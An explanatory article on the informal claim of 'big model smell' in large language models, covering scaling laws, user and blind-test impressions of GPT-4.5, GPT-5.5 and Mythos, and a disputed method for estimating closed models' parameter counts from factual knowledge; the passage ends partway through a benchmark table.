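# "Big model smell": the claim that very large language models have qualities benchmarks miss

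## What does "big model smell" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

"Big model smell" is an informal name for the broader knowledge, better grasp of nuance, and feel of competence that users say they notice in very large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. People who use the phrase claim that this difference exists although the usual tests miss it, and that it comes from the model's size. The phrase became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and returned in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

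### Size, training and test loss

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size usually means its parameter count. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish this count for their leading models, so outsiders estimate it. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an essay on that model's release, the researcher Nathan Lambert put the original GPT-4 of 2023 at more than a trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 at perhaps five to seven trillion, with large error bars. Size is also ambiguous because, by most accounts, GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters (the active ones) on a given piece of text. Lambert estimates about 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4 and, if the proportions stayed similar, about 600 billion for GPT-4.5.

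In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, compared this to a closed-book exam in reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. Karpathy argued that examples of thinking are "entangled" with facts in such text, so a model has to learn a great many facts to learn the thinking. That is one reason to expect a larger model to be better at more than trivia. But Karpathy thought models could eventually be smaller, because large models could help rewrite the training text into a cleaner form for smaller models to learn from.

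Post-training is everything done after pretraining to shape the model's behaviour. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, and learning from human ratings. It can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such post-training can greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics and programming without adding parameters, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is big.

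Those marks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also track a more basic number, test loss: how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Lower is better. Part of the loss will never go away, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next, and the rest is reducible. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict the loss from model size, data or compute (the amount of arithmetic spent on training). For compute, the simplest form is:

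reducible loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If a company uses ten times the compute, the reducible loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^20 times as much, or roughly a million. The exponent is a historical estimate and later researchers have refitted the curves, but the argument about big model smell depends on their general shape, in which each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

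GPT-4.5 matches the worked example almost exactly. Lambert estimated that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4, from five times the parameters and twice the data. Under the 2020 formula, that increase, which took two years and a great deal of money, cuts the reducible loss by 11%.

Whether anyone would notice the 11% improvement depends on where it falls, which the formula doesn't show because test loss is an average over all kinds of text. An improvement spread thinly over everything would be very hard to feel in conversation. If most of it fell on rare subjects and awkward requests, users who brought those would see a clear difference, but someone who wanted a dinner recipe would not. The formula is also not guaranteed to keep holding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2024 that "scaling laws" is a misnomer for what are only "empirical regularities"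 (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He was betting that they would continue but wasn't certain.

### From Claude 3 Opus to Spud

Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, says he coined "big model smell" when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came out. He recalled this on 1 April 2025, when the hosts of the live technology show TBPN (2025) asked which old model he missed and he named Opus. He said he was pretty certain he could pick out Opus "much better than chance" in a blind test against other models with equally good academic benchmark scores. He didn't expect the difference to show in a request for a recipe. He said it emerged at the extremes, when the model worked as an agent on an elaborate task, had a huge amount of context to handle, or faced a hard problem far from anything in its training.

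Anyone who felt in March 2024 that Claude 3 Opus was better than OpenAI's models had very little support from benchmark scores, so it is easy to see why someone might have wanted such a phrase. Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* dates the model to 29 February 2024 and gives it 126 points on an index that merges many benchmarks, against 125 for an OpenAI model from the month before. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the OpenAI model scored 40% and Opus 37%. A forum post from the time of the release, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, reports that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat Opus on every benchmark that had results for both, although engineers had tuned the prompts behind some of those GPT-4 scores.

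McLaughlin gave this account from memory a year after the event, and another recollection is hard to reconcile with it. In a 2025 online argument about GPT-4.5, one commenter recalled that after OpenAI replaced the original GPT-4 in ChatGPT with faster versions, users complained that the models were losing the "big model smell" even as their benchmark scores rose. But the first of those versions, GPT-4 Turbo, came out in November 2023, some months before Claude 3 Opus. Either the phrase is older than McLaughlin remembers, or the complaints came later, or the commenter was using a newer phrase for an older complaint. The last seems quite likely, since people often do this with slang.

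Users who sensed that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with a smaller model may well have been right. Interconnects reports that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and GPT-4 Turbo cost $10. It also repeats rumours that GPT-4o, the next model, had as few as 60 billion active parameters, compared with GPT-4's 200 billion. Better infrastructure explains some of the fall in price, and a smaller model probably explains much of the rest.

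By mid-2025 the phrase had an opposite. In *Claude 4 You*, a review of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, the newsletter writer Zvi saw some signs of "small model smell" in Sonnet 4, the cheaper of the two. It seemed to handle common cases well at the expense of rarer ones, for which there was Opus 4. His remark is more useful than most of its kind because he specifies that the weakness is in rarer cases, so readers know where to look for it.

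Lambert did not use the phrase in his GPT-4.5 essay, but he made a related argument. He wrote that GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try, and that its size had produced no clear jump in the abilities people measure, yet it had gone from "great to really great". He was also wary of this feeling, and thought enthusiasts were about as likely to be fooling themselves as to be perceiving a real improvement.

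In April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the phrase in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, which Kantrowitz published in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Kantrowitz asked what a forthcoming model, codenamed Spud, would do that existing models could not. Brockman said that Spud, a new pretraining run, would solve much harder problems, be more nuanced, and understand instructions and context better. He then brought up big model smell as something people talk about, saying that when models are much smarter and more capable, "they bend to you much more". As an example, he described the disappointment of having to explain to an AI something it should have worked out for itself. Later that month Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* repeated the quotation and grouped Spud with Mythos as larger models whose performance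 would show how much more models could improve by getting bigger.

Brockman was describing his own company's unreleased product, so his account calls for caution. He also used the phrase differently from McLaughlin, whose puzzle was about models with equal scores. Brockman expected Spud to score higher as well, so his "smell" is close to a synonym for being good. But he told Kantrowitz that some users might not notice the new model at all, because intelligence had never been the bottleneck for some applications, which is the same point McLaughlin made with his recipe example.

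In June 2026 McLaughlin wrote once more of having coined the phrase, and added that he no longer knew what it meant.

### Three meanings

The phrase causes confusion because users mix a guess about a model's size, a claim about its competence and a preference for a certain style of prose. Researchers could test all three, but each needs a different experiment, and a good result on one would provide little evidence about the others.

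Taken literally, saying that a model has "big model smell" is a guess that it has many parameters. The cleanest test uses models whose developers publish their size. Judges read unlabelled answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, and the experimenter counts how often they pick out the larger. With closed models such as GPT-4.5, only the company can check the judges' guesses. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand whether "larger" refers to total or active parameters, since a mixture-of-experts model can have an enormous total but only a modest number active. Even if the judges guess correctly, they might be noticing the effects of more training data rather than more parameters, because bigger models tend to be trained on more data, as Lambert assumed for GPT-4.5.

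The claim about competence is more interesting. As McLaughlin described it on TBPN, two models can get the same benchmark scores and one can still be better. To test this, an experimenter would match models on a list of benchmarks and then compare them, without labels, on difficult work that the list leaves out. The list has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the claim could never be disproved, because any new test that detected the quality would become another benchmark, and a believer could always say that the real quality lies in whatever is still unmeasured. McLaughlin seems to accept this, since he told the hosts that the need to push models to extremes was a lesson for people who design benchmarks.

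There is a decent reason to expect large models to have some competence that benchmarks don't measure. Brockman told Kantrowitz that AI developers have become very good at training models on tasks they can measure, starting with mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check perfectly. The quality of a poem is much harder to grade, so OpenAI has been less able to teach models to write good ones. If that is right, post-training can bring a small model level with a large one on tasks that can be graded, while performance on other tasks depends more on what each model learned in pretraining. Two models with equal scores could then differ on the tasks that are hard to grade. This is an inference from how the training works, and the experiment would be needed to support it.

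The last meaning is a manner of writing. McLaughlin praised Claude 3 Opus's character, saying it had a "ton of life to it", and users who dislike the bland, over-helpful style of many chatbots often suspect that heavy post-training wears such character away. The forecaster Thane Ruthenis, in a passage that Willison reproduced, argued that a better personality can easily inflate a model's result on an informal "vibe check" of how smart it feels. He guessed that this explained most of the affection for one version of Anthropic's Sonnet. Summaries from Deep Research, OpenAI's report-writing tool, had misled him in a similar way, seeming dense and intelligent until he learned to recognise the filler.

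A developer could test the idea about manner by giving one copy of a pretrained model light post-training and another copy heavy post-training, then asking readers which they prefer. Both copies have the same number of parameters, so size could not explain a preference. Small models can also pick up a large model's manner by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a reader who admires a small model's prose may wrongly assume the model is very large. Lambert thought it likely that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4.5 into the version of GPT-4o current in early 2025, and that the smaller model's speed had then allowed better post-training.

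## What did users notice in GPT-4.5, and how far can impressions be trusted?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", at first only for developers and for ChatGPT subscribers who paid $200 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) made some claims that are easy to check, such as broader knowledge. It also made several that are harder to check, saying that talking to the model felt more natural, that it picked up subtle cues with more nuance and "EQ" (emotional intelligence), and that it had stronger "aesthetic intuition".

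The announcement illustrated GPT-4.5's EQ with a message from someone having a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sentences of sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. The comparison answer lists six numbered suggestions, including a study plan. Most people would prefer GPT-4.5's reply, but a developer could train a small model to answer briefly and ask a question, so the example is weak evidence for an effect of size.

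Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned users that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" and described it as a "different kind of intelligence" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). Altman had a commercial interest in the model, but many people without one agreed with him.

### What users reported

In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gathered dozens of social media reactions and found a consensus that the model had a lot of big model smell. Many of the posts express only enthusiasm. For example, one user promised that anyone who talked to GPT-4.5 for long enough would agree it was the best model anywhere. A few of the posts are specific enough to be useful.

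Scott Wu, who runs the coding-agent company Cognition, reported that GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar overall scores on his company's benchmark. But GPT-4.5 did better on tasks involving software architecture and interactions between systems, while Claude did better on plain coding and editing. This is close to McLaughlin's description of two models with equal scores but different strengths. However, Wu found the difference by breaking a benchmark score into its parts, so the benchmark had measured a difference that the overall scores didn't show.

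Another user, posting as Captain Sude, thought GPT-4.5 had "deep pockets" of knowledge and was better at easy questions on very niche topics. He suggested building a large test from such questions. The economist Tyler Cowen said GPT-4.5 had made him laugh more that week than any human had. He saw the model as an attempt to improve only aesthetics, but still rated it more highly than almost anyone else whose views he had read.

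Two users explicitly said GPT-4.5 had big model smell. One, posting as Sully, said it definitely did and called it the first model with genuine taste in writing, though he still preferred Claude 3.7 for code. The other, Rob Haisfield, said the smell meant that the model was smart, wise and creative in ways other models weren't, and compared it to Claude 3 Opus. He also got a similar impression from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although he considered GPT-4.5 "hands down the biggest model available". If he was right about both the smell and the sizes, a model doesn't have to be the biggest available to have big model smell.

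### The sceptics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take*, called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger". He pointed out that it still hallucinated and made stupid errors, and that on some measures it was barely better than the latest Claude. Futurism's *OpenAI Screwed Up GPT-4.5* quotes an anonymous expert who told the technology site Ars Technica that the model was a "lemon" whose performance did not justify its price.

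The two verdicts contradict the enthusiasts less directly than they seem to. A model can be funnier than its predecessor and still make stupid errors, or be slightly better and still be a terrible buy. Marcus, like Altman, was not a neutral judge. By his own account, he had predicted a nothing burger before the release.

Lambert liked GPT-4.5, but he judged that it had gone from "great to really great" and that enthusiasts might be deceiving themselves. In his Interconnects essay he admitted that he had expected this round of scaling to have obvious effects. He noted that the two improvements OpenAI highlighted, fewer hallucinations and more emotional intelligence, are hard to notice in casual testing. He planned to keep using the model for its reliability but did not think it was worth paying more for.

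A commenter under Mowshowitz's post made what is probably the best sceptical argument. After the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, users quickly shared examples in which the new model was obviously different. With GPT-4.5, they shared pairs of jokes and poems that looked very similar and were bad in the same way, then argued about who had the taste to see which was better. The commenter took this appeal to taste as an accidental admission of defeat, because nobody had needed taste to see the earlier improvements.

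Karpathy remembered the earlier releases differently. In notes reproduced in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), he described a hackathon two years earlier where people looked for prompts that showed GPT-4 outperforming GPT-3.5. They found some, but clear-cut examples were rare. With GPT-4.5 he felt he was back at the same hackathon, with everything a little better in ways that were not "trivial to point to". The commenter agreed that GPT-4's advantages were mostly in obscure or tricky cases, but the two disagreed over whether people who looked for such cases in GPT-4.5 would find them.

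### Blind tests of preference

In OpenAI's own comparison, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries, depending on the type. The podcast host Nathan Labenz identified the 63.2% as the figure for professional queries. OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of testers or queries, or whether the testers knew which model had written which answer.

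These are modest margins. If testers truly preferred GPT-4.5's answer on some queries and chose at random on the rest, a 57% win rate would require a true preference on only 14% of queries, because GPT-4.5 would also win half of the remaining 86% by chance. A 63.2% win rate would require a true preference on about 26%. The real pattern was surely more complicated, since testers must sometimes have preferred GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz wished that OpenAI had given them an "about the same" button.

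Labenz thought people were underestimating the 63%. He recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30, and almost everyone regards that as a big step. To compare the two, he converted the win rate to the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ loss rate)

On the Elo scale, GPT-4's 70% win rate over GPT-3.5 is a lead of about 147 points. GPT-4.5's win rate over GPT-4o was 63.2% on professional queries, a lead of about 94 points, and 57% on the others, a lead of about 49. Its lead was therefore nearly two-thirds the size of GPT-4's on professional queries and a third the size on the others. That is large enough for a heavy user to notice over a few weeks, but too small for anyone to be confident about after a handful of chats.

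Testers can also prefer a model for reasons other than competence. One user complained that GPT-4.5 lavished praise on people, with real insights mixed in, and a tester who enjoys praise may well vote for the model that gives it.

Karpathy ran a more public test, in which anyone could vote. He posted five prompts, chosen for qualities such as creativity and humour where GPT-4.5 was supposed to be better, each with unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* reports that GPT-4.5 got 56%, 43%, 35%, 35% and 36% of the vote on the five prompts. It lost on four of them and averaged 41%.

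The Algorithmic Bridge reports these shares without vote totals, but the number of voters matters less than the number of prompts. More votes would measure more precisely which of two poems the public preferred, but would add little evidence about which model would win on another prompt. If the two models were equally likely to win any given prompt, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Even if the public would favour it on 57% of all such prompts, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. The polls therefore don't refute OpenAI's figures, but they make it hard to believe that GPT-4.5's writing was so much better that any reader could see it.

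The blinding was also imperfect, because readers who know a model's habits can recognise it without a label. The Algorithmic Bridge's author thought one of the answers resembled the current GPT-4o and voted for it, finding it fresher and less formulaic.

Karpathy called the result awkward and offered several explanations. Perhaps "high-taste testers" had noticed something new in GPT-4.5 and the "low-taste" majority had outvoted them. The enthusiasts may also have been "just hallucinating things", the examples may have been poor, or the models may have been close and the sample far too small, and all of these explanations could be true. After two days of use, he still felt that GPT-4.5 had a "deeper charm" and was laughing more at its jokes.

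The explanation from taste is worth taking seriously, even though it sounds like an excuse. The writer Nabeel Qureshi, who found the difference between the two poems stark, pointed to research in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. If that finding holds, a popular vote is a poor guide to which poem is better. Another commenter under Mowshowitz's post changed his mind in GPT-4.5's favour after a closer reading.

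But Mowshowitz's own votes count against this defence. He believed that GPT-4.5 had excellent taste, and he had better reason than most voters to know what to look for. Yet he preferred GPT-4o's answer in three of the same five pairs, each time because he thought both answers were bad and GPT-4o's was slightly less awful. He also warned that "taste" can become circular, meaning whatever people with taste prefer. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing the judges first, for example a group of poetry editors, and then giving them several hundred unlabelled pairs. If the editors agreed with one another and favoured the larger model, the high-taste explanation would be much more plausible.

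### The Turing test

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4.5 also did very well in a much more careful experiment. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 of these games. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would be judged the human half the time.

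The researchers gave some systems only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a detailed persona. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA (a 1960s rule-based chatbot) | not applicable | 23% |

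Comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with GPT-4o's 21% overstates how much more human the bigger model seemed, because GPT-4o never received the persona. Under the same brief instruction, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and GPT-4o 21%, and neither did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate by 37 points, far more than the gap between any two of the language models under the same instructions.

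Llama's results are even harder to explain by size. Without the persona, Llama did about as well as GPT-4.5. Llama has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every piece of text. By Lambert's rough estimates, GPT-4.5 had more than ten times as many total parameters and about one and a half times as many active ones. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did beat Llama, by 73% to 56%. Its size may have helped it play the part, but so may its post-training, which was done by a different company from Llama's.

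The persona had little to do with big model smell. Jones and Bergen told the model to be a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words and does not have "expansive world knowledge". Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. To win, a model had to hide its broad knowledge, the quality most obviously connected to size.

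### What else could explain the impressions

Almost everyone who praised or mocked GPT-4.5 had picked it by name. They knew that it was OpenAI's largest model and that developers paid 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and they had probably read Altman's post about its "magic". This could have pushed opinions either way, because someone who has just paid $200 for access wants to find something special, while someone who expected GPT-5 will be annoyed by anything less. Karpathy, who is unusually good at this kind of testing, wrote that he feared confirmation bias and small samples were making his own "vibe checks" misleading.

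An experimenter could measure the effect of the name by showing everyone the same answers, labelled "GPT-4.5" for half the readers and "GPT-4o" for the other half. Any difference in the ratings would come from the label. Without such a measurement, it is safest to give the blind results, which are less striking, much more weight than the posts.

Even a blind test could not separate the effects of size from those of post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones, and says they improved GPT-4.5's "understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". Users were attributing both qualities to size. OpenAI does not say how much each cause contributed, but by its account size was not the only one. One sceptical user quoted by Mowshowitz guessed that any "magic" came from reinforcement learning. He thought GPT-4.5's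 creative writing was better than GPT-4o's but worse than that of Claude Sonnet or the Chinese model R1.

GPT-4o's post-training matters just as much. OpenAI had spent months refining the model, and if Lambert is right that the version in Karpathy's polls had been trained on GPT-4.5's outputs, it would have gained some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's size. Voters might then have seen little difference between the two even if size had improved GPT-4.5 a great deal. The original GPT-4 of 2023 would have been a fairer comparison, as a commenter under Mowshowitz's post suggested, though GPT-4.5 would then have had the advantage of two years of improvements in post-training. There is no comparison of closed models that isolates the effect of size, and only the companies that make them could run one.

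Later in 2025, a website let people vote blind between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the site drew more than 213,000 views in about a week, and that a slight majority of users who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The exact split means little because people chose whether to post, but a substantial minority preferred GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, to the newer flagship.

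### GPT-5.5 and Mythos

Leakers had been promising big model smell for a month when OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A programmer who writes the blog I Like Kill Nerds used the model for most of a day and reported that it "feels a lot like GPT-5.4", a polished version of what already existed. He still preferred using it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, because it "just feels nicer". It picked up context he hadn't spelled out and left the rest of his code alone when he asked for a change.

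Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the smell in almost the same way, as not having to explain things that the model should work out for itself. The programmer denied that the new model was a leap, but he described the quality Brockman had promised as a small pleasant surprise. Expectations may explain much of this, since someone who had heard nothing about Spud might have written a more excited post about the same experience. The programmer also warned that new models feel magical for about two weeks before users notice the flaws, and he had had this one for a day.

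The same month, Anthropic took a more systematic approach. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, includes for the first time a largely qualitative section called "Impressions". Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, so outsiders could not form their own impressions. It also argued that formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character. It asked readers to treat the observations as illustrative, not as evidence for or against the formal results.

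Anthropic's staff described Mythos as a thinking partner that questioned how they framed a problem, kept its position when they disagreed, and was funnier than earlier models. Testers said that, for the first time, they could hand a model programming jobs that took many hours and come back later. When they worked alongside it step by step, the benefit was less clear, and some found it too slow. These reports fit McLaughlin's earlier claim that the difference between models emerges in long, elaborate tasks. But they don't show a quality that benchmarks had missed, because Mythos also scored far higher than its predecessor on many benchmarks.

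The same confounds apply. The testers were employees who knew they were using their company's most capable model, and Mythos had undergone substantial post-training. Part of the section summarises Mythos's description of its own behaviour, produced after it was given staff discussions about itself, and Anthropic cautions that the model tends to produce "overly crisp stories".

The section is more useful than most posts about GPT-4.5 because many of its observations are concrete enough to check. For instance, Mythos responded to emotional messages by acknowledging the feeling and asking what kind of support the user wanted, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice under bold headers. OpenAI had drawn nearly the same contrast with its failed-test example about thirteen months earlier. A researcher could send a thousand such messages to both models and count the numbered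 lists in the replies, then repeat the count on models of known size with the same post-training.

Other observations don't fit the idea of big model smell well. Users usually say that a big model understands what they mean without a long explanation. But Mythos wrote densely and assumed that readers shared its context. It described itself as writing for a reader who already knew what it knew, "and that's frequently nobody". Some staff had trouble following it and sometimes had to ask it to explain.

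## Which of these qualities can be measured?

Knowledge is by far the easiest to measure of the qualities users attribute to big models, because questions about obscure facts have right answers and graders don't have to rely on taste. Theory also gives good reason to expect larger models to know more.

### Why facts take up room

Suppose a model has to know the year a certain university opened. There are perhaps 500 plausible years, and picking one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. The model can't work out the year from general principles, so it has to store those 9 bits in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites experiments that put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By that estimate, the year uses up the capacity of two to five parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters can hold at most 250 to 500 gigabytes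 of facts.

Unlike the founding dates of universities, which a model has to memorize one by one, a skill can be learned as a compact procedure that covers many cases. A model that has learned how to add can add numbers it has never seen, without storing every possible sum. Developers can also find better ways to teach a procedure, so that a smaller model can learn what once took a larger one.

How often a fact appears in the training text matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of papers to specialities with fewer than 50. They then checked the references against library databases. Their formula for the quality of the references is:

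quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula explained 60% of the variation in quality.

The S shape helps explain why users disagree about big models. Size makes the most difference on moderately obscure topics, because small models already do well on widely covered topics and every model fails on extremely obscure ones.

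OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-4.5's knowledge with SimpleQA, its own benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate, here the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, of 37.1% for GPT-4.5, 61.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini. Since o3-mini was very good at mathematics and programming, its result shows how little reasoning helps with a fact that a model never stored. Li found much the same in 30 models he tested both with and without reasoning, which added only 2.3 percentage points on average.

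### Estimating size from knowledge

Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models. If bigger models store more rare facts, the number a closed model stores should give a rough idea of its size.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. He set the boundaries using five open models of increasing size and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs in tier 4 if a model with 235 billion parameters got it right and one with 32 billion didn't. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six models got wrong. Li then tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

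| Tier | Example of a fact | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
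| 7 | Country that contains Tadekho Hill | 2.2 |

The gains are largest in the middle tiers, as the S-shaped curve would predict. Averaged over all seven tiers, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.910, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li's fitted line is:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

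GPT-5 scored 76.5% with reasoning switched on. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.765 and dividing the result by 0.159 gives 3.29, the base-10 logarithm of roughly 2,000. The parameter count is in billions, so the estimate is about 2.0 trillion parameters. The same calculation gives about 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%.

Six extra points more than doubled the estimated size, so small errors in the score produce large errors in the estimate. Li's 90% range runs from about a third of each estimate to three times it, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. He also had very few open models of a trillion parameters or more to check the upper end of the line.

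Some estimates are off by much more than a factor of three. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the estimate from its score is 1.5 trillion. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the estimate from its score without reasoning is 181 billion. Based on those two scores alone, the smaller model would appear to be eight times the size of the larger one.

Refusals are another problem. Li gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a cautious model looks like an ignorant one. His method estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Li attributes the fall to later versions refusing far more often, not to Anthropic's models shrinking, and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. The effect can be large. On tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused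 15%, and Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower.

### The replication

The first version of Li's paper, released earlier in 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely on social media. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran his code for *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found two serious problems.

One was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed at hard questions could get a negative score for a tier. The code then raised every negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot, so this change raised the average score of the smallest ones from about −0.39 to about 0.05, while the largest models rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The uneven increase made the line relating score to size much flatter, so a given rise in score implied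 a much bigger rise in size.

The other problem was the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of them as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Li's answer key also listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" could lose a point.

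Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the gap as evidence that the method's estimates for closed models were unreliable, and didn't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li agreed in a comment on their post that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. He wrote that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review.

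In the revised version, which is the source of the figures above, Li no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so tier scores can't go negative and the floor at zero has no effect. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions and now reports ranges as well as single estimates. But the estimates still depend heavily on the penalty. Going from no penalty to the heaviest one he tried raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. The fit to the open models barely changes, so it can't be used to choose the right penalty for the closed ones. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves the researcher nothing to tune. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

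The link between knowledge and size held up in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence tried, and other tests support it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions about obscure matters on which sources give differing accounts, and counted how often a model recalled all the verified answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5.48% of the time on average, and the best one with more than a trillion did so 52.38% of the time. (Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but it would be large anyway.) *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses how well a model continues famous texts to estimate its minimum size.

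Li's scores also bear on the old complaint that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with smaller models. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4 (65.4% against 68.6%), which fits the complaint, but GPT-4 Turbo scored higher (72.2%). Differences this small are weak evidence in either direction. Li did not test GPT-4.5, the model that made "big model smell" famous.

### Total or active parameters?

A mixture-of-experts model seems to hold about as much knowledge as its total parameter count would suggest. Among the 41 such models in Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if different parts of the network store different facts, because a part that is idle for most text can still store facts needed for other text.

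In the first version of the paper those figures were 79% and 51%, but Benjamin and Lawrence thought this overstated the difference, partly because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters. When they tested each count on models left out of the fit, active parameters predicted only about 13% worse than total parameters. But they found that a model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones had about as much knowledge as an ordinary 600-billion-parameter model, which is hard to explain if only active parameters matter.

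This doesn't settle which parameter count matters for nuance or judgement. Those might depend more on how much computation a model does for each word, and therefore on its active parameters. If so, two models could know the same number of facts and still feel quite different to use.

### Why ordinary benchmarks hide size

Li also collected developers' published scores on four well-known benchmarks, with 10 to 30 open models for each. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of it. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with PhDs score about 65%.

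| Benchmark | Variation in scores explained by size | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69% | 0.82 |
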